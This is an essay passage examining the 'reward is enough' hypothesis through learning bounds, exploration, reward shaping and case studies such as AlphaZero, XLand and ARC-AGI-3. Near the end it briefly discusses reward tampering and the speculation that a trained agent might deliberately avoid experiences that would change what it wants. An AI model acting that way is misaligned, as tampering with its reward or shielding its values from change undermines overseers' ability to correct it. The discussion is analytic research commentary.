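An agent that assumes nothing about its environment can't apply what it learns in one state to another. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved how expensive this can be. They considered algorithms that play episodes of a fixed length and then recommend a policy. For any such algorithm that is reliable in every finite environment, there is an environment in which it needs, on average, at least

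H³SA ln(1/δ) / (3456ε²)

episodes, where:

- *S* is the number of states and *A* the number of actions;
- *H* is the number of steps in an episode, each with a reward from 0 to 1;
- ε is how far the recommended policy's expected return may fall short of the best;
- δ is the probability with which the algorithm may miss that target.

The theorem applies to ε up to *H*/24 and δ up to 1/16. With 344 states, 4 actions, 100 steps per episode, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.19 million episodes, or 119 million steps.

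The proof uses an environment that resembles a combination lock. The agent chooses how long to wait, up to a third of the episode, then moves down a tree of choices and takes a final action. It lands in either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step late in the episode, or a bad state, which gives none. The two states are equally likely except under one combination of waiting time, branch and final action, which makes the good state slightly more likely. With the numbers above, there are 33 × 256 × 4 = 33,792 combinations, and the right one raises the probability of the good state from 50% to about 53%. Trying one combination reveals nothing about the others, so the agent must try each many times.

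Learning can be slow even when an agent doesn't have to search. For discounted returns, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar bound of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound applies even if the agent has a simulator in which it can try any action in any state.

In the simplest case, the agent has no choices to make. A tree gives a squirrel one nut a day until the tree dies, and γ is 0.99 per day. If the tree survives each day with probability *p*, its nuts have an expected discounted value of 1/(1 − γp), which is about 75 if *p* is 99.66% and about 77 if *p* is 99.70%. To estimate the value to within 1, the squirrel must tell these two cases apart. But if it watches such trees for a total of 3,000 days, it should expect about 10 deaths in the first case and 9 in the second. No method can use that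 evidence to identify both cases correctly more than 90% of the time. A patient agent cares about distant rewards, which can depend on events too rare to measure quickly.

Both bounds concern the worst case, so they don't show that learning is this slow in a real wood or kitchen. They also aren't evidence against reward in particular. The environments in these proofs differ only in how likely one state is to follow another, so an agent that learned by predicting what happens next would face the same bounds.

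The bounds do give another reason why an agent in a rich environment must generalise. It has too little experience, as well as too little memory, to treat every situation separately. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such results, explains that when states share some structure, an agent can exploit it so that the amount of experience it needs depends less on *S* and *A*. The dependence on accuracy remains, so halving ε still requires four times as much experience.

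This helps to explain why Silver and colleagues don't guarantee sample efficiency. They write that the speed of learning will depend on the environment, the algorithm and its "inductive biases", the assumptions it uses to generalise. Their conjecture that agents will succeed "in practice" therefore depends partly on whether the natural world has structure and whether agents can have assumptions that match it.

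### How much information an attempt provides

A reward that only marks success or failure limits learning in another way. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, the outcome of an attempt provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is at most 1 bit, when success and failure are equally likely. If the agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a success provides about 10 bits but hardly ever happens, while a failure provides only 0.0014 bits because it was almost certain. The average is about 0.011 bits, so the agent needs about 88 attempts to gain one bit.

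For example, a policy for an environment with 100 states and 4 actions takes 200 bits to write down. Suppose that every such policy is equally likely to be the right one and that an agent learns only from success and failure. The agent then needs at least 200 attempts to identify the right policy, or about 17,500 if its success rate stays at one in a thousand.

Predicting text provides much more information than reward does. During pre-training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) and is then given the actual one. If 100,000 tokens are equally likely, being given the right one provides 16.6 bits. A model that guessed a token and learned only whether it was right would get about 0.00018 bits on average. *bits per sample*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, gives the example of completing "The sky is". A model trained by prediction learns that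 the next word is "blue", while one trained by reward might learn only that "halcyon" is wrong. The right answer is at least as informative as the reward, because anyone who knows the answer also knows whether the guess was correct.

The difference is even larger per unit of computation. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits of information early in pre-training and about 3 bits later, when the model can predict most text. A model learning to reason from reward may produce more than 10,000 tokens before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded, so it receives less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord concludes that training on reward provides a thousand to a million times less information per hour than pre-training.

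These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measures of how useful the information is. As Ord acknowledges, the outcome of a task is nearly always relevant to that task, while the wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of little use. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, makes this its main argument. It reports that pre-trained language models often improve greatly after as few as ten rounds of training on reward, and suggests that a few bits are enough if they all concern the task and the model is already close to solving it. An agent that starts from scratch, however, has to learn everything it needs to know from reward.

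Ord suspects that reward training produces great skill at the trained tasks but little breadth. He notes that training on one Atari game usually made it harder for DeepMind's agents to learn another. If he is right, scarce information is a more serious problem for the claim about general intelligence than for claims about particular skills.

### Atari games and what people already know

The best-known comparison between agents and people comes from Atari games. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind reported that their agent, DQN, scored at least three-quarters as high as a professional games tester on 29 of 49 games. To do so, the agent had played each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, roughly 450 times as long as the tester's two hours or so of practice.

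But the tester already knew a lot about the world. A twenty-year-old has been awake for more than 100,000 hours and has learned that objects fall, ladders are for climbing and fire is dangerous. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this knowledge helps.

Dubey and colleagues began with a simple game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Forty people, given no instructions, finished it in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 key presses or other inputs. Another forty played the same game with unfamiliar textures in place of the recognisable pictures, and needed about 2 minutes and 6,500 inputs. A learning agent needed about 4 million inputs for either version. The game gave a reward only for finishing, and standard algorithms were too slow to learn from this, so the researchers used one that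 also rewards curiosity.

They then built a larger game with a key, a door, spikes and an enemy. They made versions with different graphics but the same layout and rules, and recruited 120 people to play each one.

| What the graphics concealed | Average time to finish (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What each object was, by showing plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
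| What each object was, by showing misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Which blocks were objects, by adding decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Where a player could stand or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders looking alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All of this information at once | 20 | 40 |

People relied most on very general assumptions, for example that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. When the visual cues behind these assumptions were all removed, people moved around almost at random. The 20-minute figure probably understates the difficulty, because many people gave up and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay to keep others playing. The players also still knew which way things fall and what the arrow keys do. Rotating gravity or reversing the keys in the original game raised the average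 time to about 3 minutes.

To check whether the changes had just made the screen harder to process, Dubey and colleagues also tested an agent on similar versions of the smaller game. Most changes didn't significantly affect the agent, but it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional neural network, which processes similar patches of an image the same way wherever they appear. So even an agent that learns "from scratch" has some assumptions built in.

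Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game with hidden rewards, people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

Given these results, the Atari comparison doesn't measure how efficiently people learn from reward, because it compares an agent at the start of its learning with a person who has already learned a great deal. It does show that an agent without relevant knowledge needs a lot of experience, which is a problem for the learning claim if agents must start without it.

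Later agents needed far less experience. A common test now allows only 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, on each of 26 Atari games. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, whose median score under this limit was above the human benchmark. It learned a model of each game, which it used to plan. Ye and colleagues also trained it to predict how its internal summary of the screen would change after each action. Removing this training hurt its performance more than removing either of their other two main improvements.

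Recent theoretical results also support learning a model. Chen and colleagues report that, in the basic settings they study, methods that estimate how an environment works and then plan with that estimate need as little experience as any method can, up to logarithmic factors. Standard versions of Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions without modelling the environment, need more in some cases. As of 2026, nobody knows whether a method without a model could always match the best methods while using less memory.

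### Learning from predictions and value estimates

Silver and colleagues discuss whether reward is "too impoverished" a signal for efficient learning in complex environments. They answer that an agent can use other signals to help it obtain reward, and mention estimates of future reward, predictions of observations, and watching other agents.

Value estimates let an agent learn on steps that bring no reward. Suppose a squirrel expects a return of 2 from a clearing where it has often found nuts, and 0.5 from a nearby thicket. It walks from the thicket into the clearing and receives no reward on the way. With γ = 0.9, the estimate of the thicket's value from this step is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Moving the old estimate halfway towards this figure gives 1.15. The next time the squirrel reaches the thicket from somewhere else, it can raise its estimate for that place too. Information about the nuts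 thus spreads backwards along the paths that lead to them.

In this step, the squirrel learns by observation that the thicket leads to the clearing. It gains no new information about reward, since the clearing's value came from nuts it had already eaten. Value estimates make better use of scarce rewards by combining them with plentiful observations.

Learning to predict observations reduces the need for reward further. A squirrel that has explored a wood while full may know every path in it before it is rewarded for anything. If it then finds a nut under one oak, it can plan a route back from anywhere in the wood, having made many observations but received only one reward. The limit of 1 bit per attempt doesn't apply to this squirrel, because it learns from what happens during an attempt as well as from the outcome. *bits per sample* makes the similar point that an entrepreneur learns a lot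 from running a company, but very little of it from whether the company succeeded or failed.

In a 2016 lecture, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, had drawn a different conclusion. He compared intelligence to a cake in which learning to predict unlabelled data is the bulk, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and learning from reward is the cherry. He estimated that reward provides a few bits of information on some attempts, while predicting video can provide millions of bits per example. From this point of view, Silver and colleagues concede the main point in their reply, because it seems odd to call reward enough if an agent gets nearly all its knowledge from prediction.

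### Reward as the objective and reward as the only information

Whether LeCun's argument counts against the hypothesis depends on if reward is meant to be the agent's objective or its only source of information. If reward is the objective, it is the standard for comparing policies, and the agent can learn from other sources too. It could get almost all its knowledge from prediction and still use that knowledge entirely to maximise reward.

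For example, the squirrel's map of the wood shows the way to both the pond and the oak, but nothing in it makes either a better destination. Hunger makes the squirrel go to the oak. Even if hunger added only one bit to what the squirrel knows, it would still determine how the squirrel uses the rest of its knowledge.

An objective can also guide what an agent learns. A squirrel doesn't have the capacity to predict how every leaf will fall, and such predictions would provide a lot of information without helping it find nuts. An agent with limited capacity does better if it concentrates on predictions that affect its return. LeCun's estimates count all the information in a video, whether or not it matters to the agent.

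The scarce-information objection therefore refutes the claim that an agent can learn efficiently from reward alone, but Silver and colleagues do not make that claim, and they explicitly allow other signals. The objection also does not affect the demand claim, because that claim is about what a high return requires, not where an agent's knowledge comes from.

The learning claim is harder to defend, because when an agent also learns from other signals, it is less clear what reward has achieved. Ye and colleagues designed EfficientZero to predict its own internal states; it did not discover for itself that doing so would raise its score. Its success is therefore evidence for reward combined with a well-chosen predictive task. To credit reward with the whole result, researchers would have to show that an agent began to make useful predictions because they increased its return. Silver and colleagues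 allow for innate knowledge, but the more of it the designers supply, the weaker the claim that learning from reward produced the agent's abilities.

Other critics object to reward as the objective. In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) argue that agents trained to maximise reward on one task often struggle with new ones. They propose that an agent should also maximise its control over its own knowledge, measured by how many different forms it can reliably give that knowledge. For example, an agent playing Minecraft would learn general building techniques instead of using all its resources on one perfect fortress, and could then build a new shelter if it moved from a forest to a desert.

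This proposal still has the agent maximise a number. It differs from Silver and colleagues on whether a simple external reward, such as one for food or pebbles, would lead an agent to acquire adaptable knowledge without a separate incentive. Counting bits can't settle that. A fair test would give two agents the same observations and the same ability to learn from them, reward only one for keeping its knowledge adaptable, and compare how they cope when the environment changes.

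## Learning when rewards are rare

Some agents learn nothing from reward because they never find any. If an agent has received only rewards of 0, it has seen the same rewards it would see in a world without any, so reward gives it no basis for preferring one policy to another. Value estimates don't help, because they only spread reward that the agent has already found. If every estimate is 0 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, each update gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.

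Silver and colleagues write that when an agent's experience is long or endless, "learning is not possible" without intermediate feedback. They don't specify how often this feedback must come. AlphaZero got no feedback until the end of each game, but it played against itself, so one side won every game that wasn't a draw. An agent in a large world isn't guaranteed to find any reward.

### A lock with 20 doors

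In a hypothetical game, an agent moves through 20 rooms in a row, each with four buttons. One button opens the door to the next room and the other three send the agent back to the first room. The only reward is a 1 behind the twentieth door, and reaching it ends the game.

An agent that presses buttons at random makes 20 correct choices in a row with probability (1/4)²⁰, so it needs 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, attempts on average. At one attempt per second, this would take about 35,000 years. An agent that makes a billion attempts has less than one chance in a thousand of getting the reward.

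If the agent noticed only whether it got the reward, working through the combinations in order would still take about 550 billion attempts on average. To do much better, it must also notice which doors open.

### Exploring by counting visits

Directed exploration means choosing actions for what they might reveal. One method works as follows:

1. Count how often the agent has pressed each button in each room, and record where the button led.
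2. Assume that any button it has never pressed leads straight to the largest possible reward.
3. Plan the route that looks best under these assumptions, and follow it.
4. When an untried button turns out to lead somewhere else, record the result and plan again.

The optimism in step 2 leads the agent to explore whatever it knows least about. The agent then either finds the reward or learns a fact it doesn't need to test again.

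In the lock, the agent presses each wrong button at most once. With three wrong buttons in each of 20 rooms, it fails at most 60 times. A failure in room *k* takes *k* presses, because the agent first has to open the *k* − 1 earlier doors, which it already knows how to do. The failures take at most 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 630 presses, and the successful attempt takes 20 more, so the agent needs at most 650 in total.

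With *n* doors and *A* buttons per room, it needs at most (A − 1)n(n + 1)/2 + n presses, which grows with the square of the number of doors. Doubling the lock to 40 doors raises the maximum to 2,500 presses, while random pressing would take about 10²⁴ attempts.

If the buttons sometimes fail, the agent has to try each one more than once. A common solution is to add a bonus of β/√N to the reward for an action that the agent has tried *N* times, where β sets the size of the bonus. If β is 1, the bonus falls from 1 after the first try to 0.5 after four tries and 0.1 after 100.

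Satinder Singh, who later co-wrote "Reward is enough", and Michael Kearns proved in 2002 that an agent can explore efficiently in any finite environment whose state it can see. With high probability, it gets close to the best possible return after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, the accuracy required and how far ahead rewards matter.

But the number of states can itself be enormous. Suppose every button in the lock opens a door, each sequence of presses leads to a different room, and only one of the 4²⁰ final rooms contains the reward. Counting visits now only stops the agent from repeating itself, so it needs about 550 billion attempts on average. The agent faces the same number of choices and the same reward as before, but the original lock was easier because the agent could immediately see the effect of a wrong button.

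Counting also requires the agent to recognise places it has been before. An Atari screen has 33,600 pixels, and a small change in an enemy's position produces a different image. An agent that counted exact images would find most of them new and would get nearly the same bonus everywhere. It needs a way to judge which images are alike, and the guarantee for finite environments doesn't provide one.

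### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of exploration. To earn its first points, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, get past a rolling skull and climb another ladder to a key. Most mistakes are fatal. DQN, which explored by occasionally acting at random, scored 0 in 2015, while a professional games tester averaged about 4,400.

In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues trained a model to estimate how familiar each screen was and used its estimates as approximate counts. After 50 million frames, an agent that received a bonus for unfamiliar screens had reached 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level, while an agent without the bonus had reached two.

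Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI introduced random network distillation in 2018. One neural network, with fixed random weights, converts each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers from the screens that the agent visits. Its error is larger on new screens than on familiar ones, so the size of the error can serve as the bonus. After nearly two billion frames, or about a year of continuous play, this method averaged 8,152 points, more than the tester scored.

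Burda and colleagues chose this bonus partly to avoid a known problem with curiosity. If an agent earns a bonus whenever it fails to predict what comes next, it could stay forever in front of a television showing random pictures. The fixed network always gives the same numbers for the same screen, so its output contains no randomness that could keep earning the agent a bonus.

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, records the places it has reached, repeatedly returns to one and explores from there. It then trains a policy to reproduce its best routes reliably. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, it averaged more than 43,000 points, or more than 650,000 when the researchers also gave it information such as the player's position and room. The original version returned to a place by restoring a saved copy of the game, which no animal can do in the real world.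 A 2021 version could also learn to return by playing the game.

These agents solved the problem of rare reward in one game without human demonstrations. They had to play a great deal, and their designers chose how they would explore.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Getting a diamond in Minecraft requires a longer chain of steps. The player starts by collecting wood, and needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. Each world is different, and the diamonds are deep underground.

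Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that their algorithm, DreamerV3, was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. It learns a model of the game and improves its policy on sequences that the model generates. It reliably found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. Some of the other algorithms they tested got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

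However, the agent received +1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode, starting with a log and ending with a diamond. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks break faster than in the normal game, because an agent exploring at random rarely holds down one button for long enough. The result shows that an agent can learn every skill in the chain by trial and error when it gets a reward at each stage, but not that a reward for diamonds alone would have been enough.

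Human data can partly replace exploration. In 2022, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos, then trained it further with rewards for items leading to a diamond pickaxe. It learned to make diamond pickaxes in some episodes. An agent trained from random weights with the same reward function obtained almost no reward. Imitation had made the first model likely to chop wood and craft tools, so it came across rewards that the other agent almost never found.

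### Unfamiliar games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of turn-based games in which an agent must explore and work out the goal for itself. ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind the test, keeps some games hidden so that systems can't memorise them. People can solve all the games. Scores depend on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a system can't do well by trying everything.

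The first AI systems tested on ARC-AGI-3 scored close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. But Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored only 2.55% that month, although it scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series.

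The scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with one that also let it keep its hidden reasoning and condense long conversations. Most of that gain came from the change in memory, with no further training on reward. The November scores are probably from the second harness, since the same table gives GPT-6 99.95%.

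Before the benchmark's launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games the systems could solve. With the more generous harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan.

Astra's performance is evidence that an AI system can explore an unfamiliar environment efficiently, but Astra did not acquire that ability from reward alone. Like the other leading systems, it is built on a model pre-trained on human data, and OpenAI credits both pre-training and reinforcement learning for its abilities. Human writing contains a lot of information about how games work and how people investigate things they don't understand, so it is hard to tell how much of Astra's ability to explore comes from reward.

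Some of the progress may also be specific to this kind of puzzle. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, and suggested that reinforcement learning on similar puzzles might explain its gain. On a private set of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 did about as well as two other models. ARC Prize says its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

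### When added rewards give away the answer

Curiosity bonuses and rewards for intermediate steps help agents find rare rewards. Critics can object that reward is then no longer enough, because the designer has encoded the desired behaviour in these additions. Whether they are right depends on what the designer had to know. The lock's combination contains 40 bits, 2 for each door.

| Reward added to the lock | What the designer must know | How much of the combination it contains |
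|---|---|---|
| 1 for each correct button, listed by room | The whole combination | 40 bits |
| 1 for each door that opens | That the reward is behind the doors | None |
| A bonus for rarely visited rooms | That exploring new places is likely to lead to reward | None |

A reward for pressing listed buttons specifies the whole solution, as does the tailored reward for an arbitrary policy. A reward for opening doors has the same definition in all 1.1 trillion possible locks, so it can't contain any lock's combination, and the agent has to learn those 40 bits from the environment. But the designer has still told the agent that doors matter, which wouldn't help it gather nuts in a wood. The bonus for new places requires even less prior knowledge, and designers can use it in Montezuma's Revenge as well as in the lock.

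DreamerV3's rewards for items resemble the reward for opening doors. They indicate which items are useful but not how to find a tree or dig a mine. DreamerV3 learned those skills by pursuing the item rewards, as the hypothesis predicts, but people who knew the game chose the order of the milestones.

Added rewards can also change which policy is best. Suppose the agent in the lock receives 1 every time it opens a door, and γ = 0.99. Opening all 20 doors and collecting the final reward returns about 19. Opening 19 doors, pressing a wrong button to start again, and repeating this forever returns about 95. DreamerV3 avoided this problem by rewarding each item only once per episode.

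Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a more general solution in 1999. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s′*. Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the additions have a discounted total of

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

provided that potentials are bounded and the potential is 0 wherever the game ends. Every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. If the potential rises with each room, the agent gains by moving forward and loses when it goes back.

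Such additions leave the goal unchanged, but they can reveal the solution. If the designer sets each state's potential to the best return available from that state, the agent only needs to look one step ahead to choose well, because the designer has already done the planning.

In a footnote, Silver and colleagues allow an agent's internal reward to be "distinct from, but chosen to service, the design goal". A curiosity bonus that helps a robot clean a kitchen is therefore compatible with their hypothesis. Without some limit, though, a defender could choose an internal reward that encodes the behaviour, which would revive the triviality objection. A reasonable limit is that the designer must fix the internal reward before knowing which environment the agent will face. This would allow the bonus for rarely visited places but rule out the Minecraft milestones.

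Curiosity may not need a reward of its own. Suppose one tree gives a squirrel 1 nut a day, and an untried tree either gives 3 nuts every day, with probability 0.2, or never gives any. On the first day, trying the new tree brings 0.6 nuts on average instead of 1. From then on, the squirrel can visit whichever tree is better, for an average of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 nuts a day. Over *T* days, exploring brings an average of 0.6 + 1.4(*T* − 1) nuts, compared with *T* from the known tree, so a squirrel that wants only nuts should explore if it has at least three days left.

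In this sense, exploration is another ability that serves reward. But the squirrel needs to know that about one untried tree in five is good, and it can learn this only by exploring some trees. Its first explorations must therefore have another source, such as random behaviour or innate curiosity. For Astra, they may come from pre-training.

### Rewards that a learner never tries

Even an agent that receives plenty of reward may never try the action that would bring it the most. Alex Turner, who led the earlier work on power-seeking, uses this possibility to argue that we can't predict what real learners will do from theorems about optimal policies. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) discusses value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly updates the value of every state from the values of the states that can follow it. Suppose taking a drug on the other side of the world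 would bring an enormous reward. Value iteration spreads that reward back from state to state until the best policy from any starting point is to travel to the drug.

A person who learns from experience may never take a drug, so its reward never reinforces anything. Proofs that trial-and-error methods such as Q-learning will find the best policy typically assume that the agent tries every action in every state again and again. Turner points out that an AI that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself, so real agents won't meet this condition.

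For example, suppose an agent's usual action gives a reward of 1 and another action gives a reward of 100, but the agent has only a one-in-a-million chance of trying the other action at each step. Over 10,000 steps, the chance that it ever does so is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, an agent that learns only from rewards it receives would behave the same way if the untried reward were 1,000 or −1,000, even though the optimal policy depends on that reward.

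A learner can therefore fail to develop abilities that the best policy needs, as the squirrel without memory did. Reward tampering is also less of a threat to the hypothesis because a learner may never try it. The pebble agent might get the most reward by triggering its own counter, but if it has never done so, it has never been rewarded for it and may go on collecting pebbles.

Turner limits his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives. An agent with a model of the world may predict a reward it has never experienced. For example, a squirrel that has learned that oaks bear acorns can head for an oak it has never visited. In a comment on the post, Jacob Cannell objects that an agent able to foresee how a reward would change it should also foresee the reward and go after it.

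Paul Christiano and Steven Byrnes also disagree in the comments about how much incomplete exploration matters. Christiano doubts that it would lead an agent to value completing a task instead of getting reward, unless the two coincided perfectly in practice. Byrnes replies that they might coincide in the agent's first few experiences, and that if the agent had come to care about the task by then, it might deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it wants. He adds that no sensible designer would want complete exploration, since the agent would have to try dropping an anvil on its own head. Their disagreement is about what a trained agent would want, so it doesn't affect Turner's point that convergence theorems rely on exploration that real agents can't carry out.

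This point doesn't necessarily refute the learning claim, which doesn't require optimal behaviour. A pebble collector that never thinks of quarrying rock may still learn to predict tides and persuade people to help, if it comes across the rewards for doing so. What it learns depends on which rewards it can reach and whether each new ability makes the next reward easier to find. Opening one door in the lock doesn't help the agent guess the next button, but in a natural environment, learning to walk makes it easier to find food, and learning to talk makes it easier to learn almost everything else.

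## What systems trained on reward have shown

Designers always give a system more than a reward. We can judge what a trained system shows about the learning claim only if we know what earned reward, what the designers built in, and which other abilities the system acquired. AlphaZero is a good first example because its designers listed nearly everything they built in.

### AlphaZero and its built-in help

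Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a program with a single neural network. The network takes a board position and gives a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the final outcome. The program starts with random weights and learns as follows:

1. Before each move, it simulates 800 continuations of the game, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves it has seldom tried.
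2. It picks a move in proportion to how often the simulations chose it. The same network plays both sides.
3. When the game ends, it receives the outcome *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights, where π is the share of simulations that chose each move.

Reward enters this formula only through *z*. The network learns which moves to favor by imitating the search, which can look further ahead because it has an exact model of what every move does. The next search then starts from a better network.

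AlphaZero trained by playing 44 million games of chess against itself, which took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. It then played 100 games against the champion program Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It also discovered the 12 chess openings that people play most often. In shogi (Japanese chess), it won 90 of 100 games against the champion program Elmo. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, calls it the first program to be both general and strong, although it needed a separately trained network for each kind of game.

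AlphaZero also learned concepts that nobody had specified. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could detect many human chess concepts, including some from Stockfish's handwritten evaluation function, in the activity of AlphaZero's network. Stockfish's programmers had included concepts such as king safety because they help to win games. AlphaZero arrived at similar concepts through training, which is some evidence that strong chess requires them.

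Roitblat replies in TechTalks that for reward to be enough, it would have to work without the built-in constraints. AlphaZero can't stack the stones or throw the board on the floor, because it can only output legal moves. He compares AlphaZero to a 1986 neural network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever showed that the way the network's designers represented sounds already contained the information it needed to succeed.

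Researchers have since removed or measured several of these kinds of help. The most important was access to the rules, which AlphaZero used to simulate moves. In 2020, Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published MuZero, which searches with a learned model instead. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and also learned to play Atari games. The environment still supplied the legal moves in the current position, but MuZero had to learn what those moves would lead to.

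Search was also a large part of AlphaZero's strength. For its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind reported an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A gap that large means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network alone was still roughly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. It had therefore learned a lot from reward, but the best play also needed a search method that people had designed.

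The format of the moves mattered less. AlphaZero's network represented chess moves on a grid that matched the board. When Silver, Hubert and colleagues replaced the grid with a plain list of moves, training was slightly slower, but the result was almost the same. This counts against the comparison with the verb network, at least for the output, though the input was still a tidy set of grids showing each type of piece.

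Self-play gave AlphaZero an opponent of its own strength throughout training, but it also limited what the program had to learn. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does. The adversary eventually won more than 97% of its games by getting KataGo to misjudge large circular groups of stones. It otherwise played poorly, and people could learn to use the same trick. KataGo had earned a high return against copies of itself without learning a skill it needed against a different opponent.

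So a reward for winning was enough to produce a wide range of skills in the limited setting of a board game. Roitblat's remaining objection is that a general intelligence must form its own representations of new kinds of problem. AlphaZero can't be evidence on that point, because its designers had already represented each game as positions and moves.

### Agents trained on many simulated tasks

XLand is a simulated 3D world that DeepMind built to train agents on many tasks. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) gave an agent a reward of 1 at each step when its current goal was satisfied and 0 otherwise. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to see an opponent who is trying to hide. The agent saw the world in first person and received a description of its goal, but it could not see the reward.

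The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had not seen in training. In one test, it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor without a ramp, though every training world had ramps. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing may have been only a general habit of disturbing things when stuck.

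The training involved much more than reward. The agent's network had a special component for attending to goals, and the researchers trained five generations of agents, each of which began by imitating the best of the previous one. Two further methods mattered especially in the early generations:

- Dynamic task generation chose tasks on which the agent rarely scored highly but usually did better than an agent acting at random.
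- Self reward-play rewarded the agent for achieving a goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again, which encouraged it to change things in the world.

An agent trained with both methods earned some reward on 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps, or about 68 years of play, while an agent trained without them learned no meaningful policy. Later in training, removing dynamic task generation alone reduced performance by about 65%.

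This counts against a version of the learning claim in which any competent learner will succeed if it has a reward and a rich environment. XLand was rich, but an agent that received only the ordinary reward, on tasks not selected to suit it, learned nothing useful. But neither method included instructions for hiding or building a ramp, since both apply to any goal in XLand. It is less clear that an agent in the natural world would encounter tasks in such a convenient order.

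The XLand experiments also test a somewhat different idea from "Reward is enough", which predicted that general intelligence could come from a single reward in a single environment. Stooke and colleagues used a huge number of goals and worlds, and gave the agent each goal. Nobody yet knows whether an agent pursuing one reward in XLand would have to find similar subgoals itself.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, extended XLand with hidden rules, such as one that replaces a yellow sphere and a black cube with a new object when they touch. The agent, AdA, attempted each task several times in a row and kept its memory between attempts. After training, it could work out the rules of an unfamiliar task within minutes, about as quickly as trained human players, without further changes to its network's weights.

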